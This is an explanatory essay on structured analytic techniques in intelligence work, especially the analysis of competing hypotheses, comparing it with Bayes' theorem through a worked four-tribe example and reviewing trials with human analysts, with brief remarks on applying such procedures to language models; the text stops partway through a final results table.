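# Structured analytic techniques: what the evidence from human analysts implies for reducing bias in AI reasoning

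## What structured analytic techniques are and why intelligence agencies adopted them

A structured analytic technique (SAT) is a fixed procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning explicit, so that others can check it and bias is reduced. For example, an analyst might fill in a table of evidence and hypotheses, or write down every assumption behind a forecast before signing it. Former US intelligence officers devised most of these procedures to counter errors that psychologists had found in human judgement.

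A language model, which is an AI system trained to produce text, can carry out the same written steps. Whether it should depends on whether the procedure helped people and whether the AI errs in the same way. Few controlled trials have tested these techniques on people, and many of those found no benefit or some harm. These results do not settle whether the techniques would help a model. A technique may have failed with analysts because they rushed through a tedious table, which a model has less reason to do. A technique may also have helped because it led colleagues to speak up in a meeting, which cannot happen when a model works alone.

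### The main techniques

The usual grouping of structured analytic techniques comes from *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 manual from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which divides them into three groups. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments more transparent, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and scenarios, as Artner, Girven and Bruce explain in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND.

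The simplest diagnostic technique is the key assumptions check, in which analysts list the assumptions a conclusion rests on and test whether each is justified. *Ask Molly* (2024), an advice column on the CIA's website, gives the example of someone who expects a tree to grow 28 inches by next year. That person should write down everything that has to be true for this to happen, such as enough rain and no insects eating the tree, and then challenge each item. In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), probably the best-known SAT, analysts use a matrix to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Analysts who use indicators list observable events in advance and periodically check which have happened.

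Two of the contrarian techniques are devil's advocacy and high impact/low probability analysis. Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the favoured view, whatever that person believes. The CIA column recommends it when "everybody knows that" something is true. It differs from authentic dissent, in which the person arguing holds the opposing view. High impact/low probability analysis builds the case for an event that seems very unlikely but would have major consequences.

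Structured brainstorming and red team analysis are imaginative techniques. In red team analysis, analysts try to predict what a foreign leader will do by reasoning from that leader's position. In a premortem, which is broadly similar, analysts imagine that a plan or judgement has already failed and explain why. One person can do a key assumptions check alone, but devil's advocacy normally takes a group, and much of its intended effect is on the group.

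### Heuer's articles and the failures of 2001 and 2002

Richards Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 and worked in operations until he moved to analysis in 1975. His interest in method came partly from the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some American officers took for a Soviet plant. Heuer concluded that they had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the events that made Nosenko look suspicious. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for the agency's analysts on what cognitive psychology had found about how people make judgements with incomplete information. The CIA published revised versions of them in 1999 as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

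The book starts from the premise that people cannot take in the world's full complexity, so they build a simplified mental model and interpret new information through it. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the introduction, highlighted the claim that knowing about one's biases does little by itself to remove them. Analysts therefore need tools to counter them. Heuer documented the biases largely through published experiments, but he had no comparable evidence for the tools. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, point out that he never tested ACH experimentally.

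CIA courses drew on Heuer's articles in the 1980s, well before the disasters that led to the official adoption of such techniques. In the mid-1990s Douglas MacEachin, then head of analysis, reviewed the agency's published papers. He judged that about a third of those meant to assist policymakers had no discernible argument for their conclusions and that another third were poorly argued. Nearly all of his directorate's analysts and managers then attended a new course, partly shaped by Heuer's work, in 1996 and 1997.

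The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed, and in October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate (the agencies' joint formal judgement) wrongly held that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In its July 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed a "collective presumption" that the programmes existed (quoted by OnTheIssues). For example, its chairman, Pat Roberts, said analysts took Iraq's purchases of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, as conclusive evidence of weapons (PBS, 2004). According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, analysts discarded information that did not fit. This is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours a belief already held. A separate commission on the Iraq failure, quoted by RAND in 2008, called analysts "too wedded to their assumptions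 about Saddam's intentions".

The committee also found that the agencies already had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions and had not used them. Advocates of SATs can take that as proof that the techniques needed enforcing, though sceptics can answer that years of training had evidently not changed what analysts did under pressure. The CIA chose enforcement, and in the same week as the report its deputy director, John McLaughlin, said that all future national estimates would include a "devil's advocate" review (Toledo Blade, 2004).

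### What the law and the directive require

According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks and the Iraq estimate together prompted Congress to pass the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 required the new Director of National Intelligence to set up a process, and make someone responsible, for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their own conclusions "as appropriate". It gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this. Section 1019 calls for regular reviews of finished reports, including whether analysts separated intelligence from their own assumptions and whether they included alternative analyses "where appropriate". Neither section mentions structured analytic techniques, so Mandel and Tetlock overstate the law when they write that it "mandated use of SATs". Their reading is understandable, since SATs were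 once called alternative analysis, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 is more demanding. The Director's office (ODNI) first issued it in 2007 and replaced it with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysts to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, including stating assumptions when an argument depends on them and assessing plausible alternative hypotheses, and requires annual training in the standards. Mandel and Tetlock take the sentence about bias to mean SATs. Many agencies probably read it the same way, but the directive doesn't require any particular technique, such as ACH.

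The techniques spread through training. By March 2008, basic SATs formed the core of the foundation courses for analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the agency wrote *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a reference for those courses. Marine Corps Intelligence, working with RAND, put together a set of 28 structured models and techniques for battlefield use.

### Adoption on face validity

The case for these techniques rested on face validity, meaning that they look as if they should work, rather than on trials. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued openly, in a passage that Artner and colleagues quote, that a technique has face validity if it is designed to counter a proven problem in human thought and appears to succeed. In August 2010, when members of an online forum for intelligence educators proposed testing ACH experimentally, Heuer asked whether common sense was not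 enough. He wrote that he would be "inclined to ignore" a test that did not replicate exactly how the agencies use the method. His concern about realism is fair, since a short laboratory exercise is very different from months of work on a classified problem. But it would apply equally to an experiment with favourable results, so accepting it leaves the technique without any evidence.

Mandel and Tetlock conclude that SATs spread because influential people in the most powerful organisation endorsed them and nobody wanted to fall behind. Artner and colleagues are more positive, inferring from the money and staff time spent on SATs that the agencies' experience has generally been good. In interviews held in 2014, they also found regional offices that reported good results on hard questions. This is weak support because the agencies had little means of knowing whether SATs worked. The researchers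 found no agency that routinely measured how SATs affected the quality of analysis, and the official programmes for grading finished reports did not try to assess accuracy. Almost all interviewees said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, particularly on short deadlines. Advocates replied that using them early saves time later in editing and coordination.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) proposed a stricter test: a method should be plausible given basic science and perform well in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. Even the face-validity argument, which starts from a proven problem in human thought, is incomplete for a language model until someone shows that the model has the same problem.

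The techniques remain standard. In its 2024 column, the CIA calls them important tools for its analysts. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a May 2026 RAND paper for analysts and their managers, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro recommend combining them with forecasting methods: explicit probabilities, measures of uncertainty and carefully framed questions. They present forecasting as an addition to scenario planning, red team analysis and other SATs. The proposal would also let others check whether a technique made analysts more accurate, because analysts would give probabilities for questions whose answers will become known.

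### Bias, accuracy and what a trial can show

A bias is an error with a consistent direction. Besides confirmation bias, the most discussed bias in this literature is anchoring, in which people base a judgement on the first important piece of information and adjust it too little for later evidence. The direction of a bias matters when choosing a remedy. Mandel and Tetlock complain that analysts are constantly warned against overconfidence, although several studies found intelligence forecasts to be underconfident, and such warnings make underconfidence worse.

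People also tend to neglect the base rate, which is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence in the particular case. Suppose 5 in 100 troop build-ups have ended in an attack, and a certain radio signal precedes 80% of the attacks but also occurs in 20% of the build-ups that do not end in attack. An analyst who picks up the signal may feel nearly sure that an attack is coming. But out of 100 build-ups, the signal should occur in 4 that end in attack and 19 that do not, so the probability of attack is 4 in 23, or about 17%.

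A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. The probabilities of three mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover every possibility must sum to 1, so an analyst who assigns them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has made a mistake that anyone can see without knowing which hypothesis is true. Verbal estimates hide such mistakes. The National Research Council asked what probability remains when one event is "unlikely" and another, mutually exclusive event has an "even chance". Directive 203 now assigns those phrases 20–45% and 45–55%, so the remainder could be anywhere from 0 to 35%.

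Accuracy is closeness to what actually happened, and a coherent set of probabilities can be wildly inaccurate. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, in remarks published by the National Academies, argued that the agencies need a numerical measure of accuracy to judge whether any new tool or training is useful.

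Analysts who score higher after a course in ACH may have improved through practice, or the second set of problems may have been easier. To separate the technique's effect from these other explanations, a trial needs a control group of similar people who face the same problems without the technique, ideally with participants assigned to groups at random. The difference between the groups' scores estimates the technique's effect.

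In a small trial that estimate is very rough. Suppose a technique raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, and a trial tests it with 25 analysts in each group, each answering one question. The trial has only about a one-in-nine chance of producing a statistically significant result, because luck typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 14 percentage points. Raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 400 people per group. Even if the two small groups scored exactly the same, the data would be compatible with a benefit or harm of up to about 28 points. Such a null result is weak evidence of no effect, but it does count against a very large benefit, and several such results together count for more than one.

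### Language models as subjects

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Users steer it with a prompt, the instructions and material that come before the answer. To have a model carry out ACH, a researcher can put the hypotheses and evidence in the prompt and describe the steps. Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because the model continues from this text, following a procedure in the trace can change the conclusion, though the trace may not fully show how the model reached it. Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on selected examples and changes its internal numbers, so the new behaviour can appear without any instruction. Prompting is roughly like handing an analyst a checklist, and fine-tuning is closer to sending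 the analyst on a course. Models are also much cheaper to test than analysts. A researcher can run one problem a thousand times with a technique and a thousand times without it, though all two thousand runs would test only that problem.

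## How the analysis of competing hypotheses works and where it departs from probability theory

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems good enough. In his account, most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the available information supports it. Often it does, but much of it would also fit other explanations, which they never consider. Few people can hold five or six hypotheses in mind while testing every report against each one, so Heuer moved the comparison onto paper.

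### The eight steps

The procedure in Heuer's 1999 book runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably by brainstorming in a group with different perspectives. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, and drop only those that evidence has disproved. Deception by an opponent is the typical case, since a well-planned deception leaves few traces.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't, such as preparations that an army about to attack would have made.
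3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart, keeping a separate record of it.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
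6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer thought the third step mattered most, because it differs most from what analysts naturally do. Working across each row of the matrix shows an item's diagnosticity, or how well it separates one hypothesis from another. His analogy is a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence of illness but poor evidence of which illness. He also illustrated this with a matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation has no diagnostic value in it, since he might say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts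 to Iraqi agents have some diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

Heuer let analysts choose their own notation, such as pluses and minuses, letters or words. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version in which analysts rate each cell −2 (highly inconsistent), −1 (inconsistent), 0 (neutral or not applicable), +1 (consistent) or +2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative ratings in each column, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first. In some versions, analysts rate the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence before they fill in its row (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*).

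### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory has its own rule for weighing evidence between hypotheses, Bayes' theorem. If exactly one of the hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$ is true, then after seeing evidence $E$ the probability of $H_i$ is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_{j} P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the base rate and $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of seeing this evidence if $H_i$ is true. The comparison between two hypotheses is simpler, because the denominator cancels:

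$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures diagnosticity. If it equals 1, the evidence changes nothing, however well it fits both hypotheses. In the earlier radio signal example, the ratio is 80% to 20%, or 4, so base-rate odds of 5 to 95 become 20 to 95, which is a probability of 4 in 23, as before. If several items of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply.

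Analysts had applied Bayes' theorem to intelligence problems before the agencies took up ACH. The National Research Council cites a 1972 account of its application to the Cuban missile crisis and a 1978 account of running estimates of the chance of war in the Middle East. Heuer came close to using the theorem when he suggested that analysts could sometimes replace the pluses and minuses in the matrix with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Such a matrix contains everything Bayes' theorem requires except the base rates.

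### A worked example with four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 UK intelligence analysts on a problem whose answer can be calculated. In the problem, a government has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant of a fictitious region and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learn twelve facts about him, which a truth serum makes reliable, and they learn how common each attribute is in each tribe.

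The table gives the probability of each observation if the man belongs to the tribe in question. Where he lacks an attribute, this is 1 minus the attribute's frequency in that tribe. For example, 90% of Acanda practise a religion, so the probability that an Acanda does not is .10. ACH does not specify how to convert probabilities to ratings. The ratings in brackets illustrate one reasonable conversion, which was not part of the trial. It rates .10 as −2, .25 as −1, .40 to .60 as 0, .75 as +1 and .90 as +2.

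| Observation | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) | .90 (+2) | .90 (+2) |
| Uses social media | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .25 (−1) | .50 (0) |
| Speaks Zebin | .50 (0) | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .25 (−1) |
| Employed | .25 (−1) | .25 (−1) | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) |
| Does not practise a religion | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) | .90 (+2) | .90 (+2) |
| Not from a large family | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .25 (−1) | .50 (0) |
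| Not educated to age 16 | .50 (0) | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .25 (−1) |
| Not of high socio-economic status | .25 (−1) | .25 (−1) | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) |
| Speaks Zimban | .75 (+1) | .25 (−1) | .75 (+1) | .25 (−1) |
| No political affiliation | .25 (−1) | .75 (+1) | .25 (−1) | .75 (+1) |
| Wears traditional clothing | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .60 (0) | .40 (0) |
| Not fair-skinned | .75 (+1) | .50 (0) | .60 (0) | .40 (0) |

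Multiplying the twelve probabilities in a tribe's column gives the likelihood of the whole description for that tribe. Multiplying that likelihood by the tribe's base rate, then dividing by the sum of these products for all four tribes, gives the probability that the man belongs to that tribe.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | .05 | .20 | .30 | .45 |
| Likelihood, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
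| Probability by Bayes' theorem | .08 | .15 | .46 | .31 |
| Probability if base rates were equal | .36 | .16 | .33 | .15 |
| ACH total (negative ratings only) | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The probabilities in the third row match those that Mandel and colleagues report. Conda is the most likely tribe and Acanda the least. An analyst who ignored the population shares would put Acanda first. An analyst who followed ACH with these ratings would rank all four tribes equally.

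The tribes tie whatever negative ratings the analyst gives to .10 and .25, because each tribe has two observations at .10 and three at .25. The tie breaks only if .40 also counts as inconsistent. Dengo then drops to last place, although it ranks second under Bayes' theorem.

### Discarded support and missing base rates

Every column contains the same five negative observations, so the tribes' likelihoods differ only in the other seven, which ACH discards. For Conda and Dengo, for example, the likelihood ratios of the first ten observations cancel exactly, leaving only traditional clothing and skin colour. Each favours Conda by .60 to .40, or 1.5 to 1. Together they favour Conda by 2.25 to 1, which outweighs the base rates' 1.5 to 1 in favour of Dengo. In the ACH matrix, both observations score 0 for both tribes.

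Mandel and colleagues give a simpler case in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second one higher because it counts only the negative ratings. Heuer set support aside because anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. He was right about evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, which has a likelihood ratio of 1. But evidence can also fit one hypothesis much better than another while being inconsistent with neither.

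Adding the positive ratings back in would give totals of −2 for Acanda, Conda and Dengo and −4 for Bango, which is still far from the right order. A tally of minuses can work in principle, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. An analyst could enter the natural logarithm of each probability and add up the column. With equal base rates, this ranks the hypotheses exactly as Bayes' theorem does. An observation with probability .90 then scores −0.11, one at .50 scores −0.69 and one at .10 scores −2.30. ACH's scale goes wrong by scoring both .90 and .50 as zero.

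Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, say that ACH will diverge from Bayes' theorem under some conditions, such as when base rates are far from equal. In this example, ACH diverges even when the base rates are equal, since the probabilities then range from .15 to .36 while the ACH totals are still tied. Leaving out the base rates is a separate fault with a large effect here, moving Acanda from last place to first. Heuer's definition of evidence is broad enough for an analyst to enter the population shares as another row, but none of the eight steps calls for it.

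### What counts as consistent, and what counts as one item

The matrix depends on judgements of consistency, but ACH does not define the word. Mandel and Tetlock list several possible meanings, including how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is in light of the evidence, and whether one necessarily follows from the other. They suspect that most analysts judge how typical the evidence seems of the hypothesis, a well-known mental shortcut and a source of the errors that ACH is meant to prevent.

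Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, retell an example by Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of the research organisation MITRE. An analyst learns that a Middle Eastern country has krypton gas, judges that this makes a uranium enrichment programme highly probable, and concludes that the country has a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-producing country may well have it without enriching uranium. The analyst directly estimates the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, without considering how often the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is false.

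Pope and Jøsang say that Heuer doesn't specify which of the two probabilities analysts should judge. That is true of his ordinary pluses and minuses, but his optional numerical version uses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook, quoted by Mandel and colleagues, uses the same probability. This reading still leaves some awkward cases. Only a quarter of Acanda have jobs, so the captive's employment looks inconsistent with Acanda. But only a tenth of Conda have jobs, so the same fact favours Acanda over Conda by 2.5 to 1.

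This matters in the fourth step, when analysts remove evidence. Employment and low socio-economic status both count against every tribe, so an analyst might delete them as useless. The totals would then be −5 for Acanda and Bango and −3 for Conda and Dengo. The deletion happens to favour Conda and Dengo, which are in fact more likely, but only because it discards evidence that pointed to Acanda and Bango.

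Analysts must also decide what makes a separate item. A report of troops massing at a border can go into the matrix as one row, or as three rows for tanks, fuel and field hospitals, and in the second form it may count against a peaceful hypothesis three times. Bayes' theorem has a place for such overlap, since the second item should enter with its probability given both the hypothesis and the first item:

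$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)$$

When cues overlap, anyone who multiplies their separate probabilities double-counts evidence, just as an ACH user does. The published answer to the four-tribe problem can double-count in the same way, because it assumes that the cues are independent within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require this assumption, though they found no sign that participants had assumed otherwise. If the people under 40 in every tribe are exactly those who practise no religion, which the stated percentages allow, the second fact adds nothing to the first. Counting the pair once gives probabilities of .26 for Acanda, .47 for Bango, .16 for Conda and .11 for Dengo, so Bango is now the most likely tribe.

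Pope and Jøsang tried to repair ACH while keeping its first and last steps. In their version, analysts estimate a base rate for each hypothesis. For most items of evidence, they also judge how likely the item would be if each hypothesis were true and if it were false. Software then uses subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs, to calculate the diagnosticity of each item and the overall likelihood of each hypothesis. This deals with the missing base rates and the ambiguity of "consistent", but it requires a computer and many more judgements.

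### Falsification and single events

Heuer justified searching for disproof by appealing to the scientific method, and his co-author Pherson later called ACH an application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that no number of observations can prove a universal claim such as "all swans are white", but one black swan refutes it. Mandel and colleagues point out that intelligence questions rarely involve universal claims. Whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, for example, is a question about one country at one time, and a single report will seldom settle it either way.

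Under Bayes' theorem, evidence strictly refutes a hypothesis only if it has zero probability under that hypothesis. None of the 48 probabilities in the tribe problem is zero. A man under 40 is unusual among Acanda, but one in ten of them fits that description, so his age cannot rule the tribe out. Treating a strong minus as a refutation therefore mistakes unlikely evidence for impossible evidence.

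In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal, Niemoczynski (2025) adds that, for Popper, surviving tests does not make a theory likely to be true. Popper's philosophy therefore gives no basis for ranking hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them. This is correct, and it removes a philosophical argument for ACH, but it does not show that the ranking is inaccurate. Niemoczynski also argues that ACH leads analysts to reject a hypothesis because expected evidence is missing, as when India conceals a nuclear test. This criticism is unfair to the procedure as Heuer wrote it, because he used India's 1998 tests to warn against that mistake. He wrote that before writing "there is no evidence", an analyst should ask whether any would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

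In Niemoczynski's own alternative, analysts rate from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, then choose the hypothesis with the highest total. In an invented case about India, concealed testing scores 20, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11. Supporting evidence now counts, but the method still omits base rates, and this omission favours hypotheses that involve concealment. Such hypotheses can explain almost any gap in the evidence, so it matters a great deal how plausible they were beforehand.

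### The case for ACH as a record of reasoning

Defenders can reply that these arithmetical objections miss the method's purpose. Heuer called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and told readers, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." The matrix is meant to make analysts consider more hypotheses, assess each one fairly and notice which few items their judgement depends on. It also leaves an audit trail, so colleagues can find the exact cell they disagree about. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible, even if they improve accuracy only modestly.

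The argument about hypotheses is persuasive. Bayes' theorem cannot help an analyst who has left the true explanation off the list. The tribe problem cannot show whether ACH helps analysts avoid this omission, because it supplies all four hypotheses. The shortage of data also favours ACH. Nobody can look up how often a government hiding a weapons programme buys a certain kind of tube, so any probability would be a judgement. But choosing between ACH scores of −1 and −2 is also a judgement, and a less explicit one.

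The audit trail is a weaker argument for ACH than it looks. Heuer wrote that an analyst who disagrees with the matrix must have left something out and should add it. This can expose a hidden assumption, but it also lets an analyst adjust the matrix until it supports a conclusion reached in some other way, and a later reader could not tell which had happened. A matrix of explicit probabilities would be at least as easy to check. Heuer also claimed more for ACH than good record-keeping, calling it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" that raises the odds of a right answer.

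### Over-correction and random error

Mandel and Tetlock raise two objections to structured techniques in general, drawing on a 2018 article they wrote with Welton Chang and Elissabeth Berdini. One extends their complaint about warnings against overconfidence to warnings against confirmation bias. An analyst may cling too long to a favoured hypothesis but may also abandon a sound one too readily, and Mandel and Tetlock suspect that general warnings produce endless second-guessing.

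Heuer reported that ACH commonly makes alternative hypotheses look more likely and leaves analysts less sure of what they thought they knew. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, and that using ACH lowers an analyst's estimate by 15 percentage points. An analyst who starts at 95% ends at 80%, which improves the expected Brier score from .1825 to .16. If the analyst instead starts at the correct 80%, the estimate falls to 65% and the score worsens from .16 to .1825. Whether ACH improves accuracy therefore depends on how overconfident analysts were before using it.

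Their other objection is that a technique with many loosely defined steps can add random error, the scatter in judgements that has no consistent direction. Such a technique looks standardised but leaves analysts with many small choices, each of which can add scatter. A procedure that removed a consistent error of 10 percentage points but added random error with a standard deviation of 15 points would make estimates worse on average, raising their mean squared error from .01 to .0225.

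Mandel and colleagues show how this could happen in ACH. Three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A, and that three items are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All of them give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how strong an inconsistency must be to earn a −2. Analyst X gives B three ratings of −2, Y gives it two of −2 and one of −1, and Z gives it three of −1. B's totals are then −6, −5 and −3. So X favours A, Y has a tie and Z favours B, although they agree about the evidence. (The paper states X's and Z's conclusions the wrong way round.)

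Real analysts vary in this way. Mandel and Tetlock cite a study in which analysts saw a letter grade for a source's reliability and a number for the credibility of its information, then judged how likely the information was to be accurate. Their agreement with one another fell sharply when the two ratings conflicted. An ACH matrix with four hypotheses and twelve items requires 48 such judgements. Dhami and colleagues examined the written work of 25 analysts who had used ACH on the tribe problem and found that only one had applied the rating rule consistently.

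## What trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses found

The four-tribe trial is the most closely documented test of ACH on working analysts, because the researchers collected both the analysts' answers and their written reasoning. Most earlier experiments had fewer than thirty participants, and several had no suitable comparison group.

### Small experiments before 2018

Robert Folker, a sergeant in the US Air Force, published one of the first comparisons in January 2000, using analysts at the joint intelligence centres that serve regional military commands. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in only one of his two experiments, according to a 2016 RAND report by Artner and colleagues. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) gave a more favourable summary, reporting that Folker had found a significant advantage for ACH over less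 formal approaches. A single test normally has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference that isn't there, so two tests have nearly a one-in-ten chance of showing at least one false difference. Even so, Folker's is the best result for accuracy in this literature, and it came from professional analysts.

In 2008 Paul Lehner and three co-authors published an experiment with 24 people, some of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The participants received evidence in stages, and a hypothesis that looked weak at first gained support later. The researchers measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who were more confident in their initial hypothesis also rated later evidence as more favourable to it. ACH reduced this bias in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts showed less of it to begin with (summarised by Dhami and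 colleagues). ACH did not make participants noticeably more willing to switch hypotheses.

Lehner's team divided the 24 people among four conditions, about six in each. A comparison between two groups of six is likely to detect only a very large difference, so the contrast between analysts and non-analysts could easily be due to chance. Some members of the control group also knew ACH and may have used it, which would hide a real benefit. A 2004 MITRE report by Brant Cheikes and colleagues had the same finding about non-analysts. Cheikes is also an author of the 2008 paper, so the report is probably an earlier account of the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

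Other small studies could not show what ACH adds to ordinary reasoning. Gregorio Convertino and colleagues (2008) studied nine teams of three students, all using a collaborative version of ACH. Every team showed confirmation bias, and the bias was stronger in teams whose members began with similar beliefs. Because no teams worked without ACH, the study could not show whether ACH reduced the bias. Kretz and colleagues gave 27 junior engineers either ACH or one of two other techniques, one for mapping links between people and events and one for extracting and weighting information. The ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. But Dhami and colleagues point out that neither alternative is mainly a method for testing hypotheses.

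Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015) compared ordinary ACH with a version that also asked 20 students for their premises and for critical questions about their arguments. The students with the extra prompts searched more completely and stated more of their assumptions. The researchers did not establish whether the prompts improved accuracy. In Kristan Wheaton's unpublished 2014 test, the group without ACH was the most accurate, but Mandel and colleagues warn that Wheaton gave too little detail to interpret the result with confidence.

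### The trial with 50 UK analysts

Mandel's team randomly assigned 50 analysts to ACH or a control group, with 25 in each. Most were new to the work, and their average experience was 14 months. The ACH group took a half-day course from their organisation's own trainers before the experiment, and the control group took it afterwards. During the experiment, each analyst worked on the tribe problem alone, on paper.

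The control analysts were instructed to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of the 25 drew an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared ACH with brief guidance, which is a harder test than comparing it with no guidance.

The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts judged the usefulness of evidence more accurately. Each analyst rated how useful the twelve facts about the captive were, and the researchers correlated these ratings with how much each fact actually improves the chance of identifying the right tribe. The average correlation was .68 in the ACH group and .17 in the control group, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Heuer had hoped that working across the rows of the matrix would have this effect.

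But the ACH group's conclusions were no better. On average, the ACH analysts' probabilities were .26 away from the answers given by Bayes' theorem, compared with .21 for the control group and .33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

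Both groups also gave incoherent probabilities. On average, the four tribes' probabilities summed to 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group, instead of 1. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a hostile or a friendly tribe, their two probabilities summed to nearly 1. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability once it has been split into parts. After the researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to sum to 1, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared. The ACH analysts' extra error had therefore come mainly from probabilities that were too high overall, and both groups were about equally poor at judging which tribes were more likely.

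To explain why better judgements about the evidence did not lead to better conclusions, Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH focuses analysts on one item of evidence at a time and then combines the items with a crude tally of minuses. They report that control analysts who rated the evidence well also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −.42 with error), whereas in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated (−.10). The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly, because with 25 people in each group, two correlations will differ by that much fairly often by chance.

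In their 2019 paper, Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written work and found that ACH made them more thorough in several ways but much less likely to use the base rates.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
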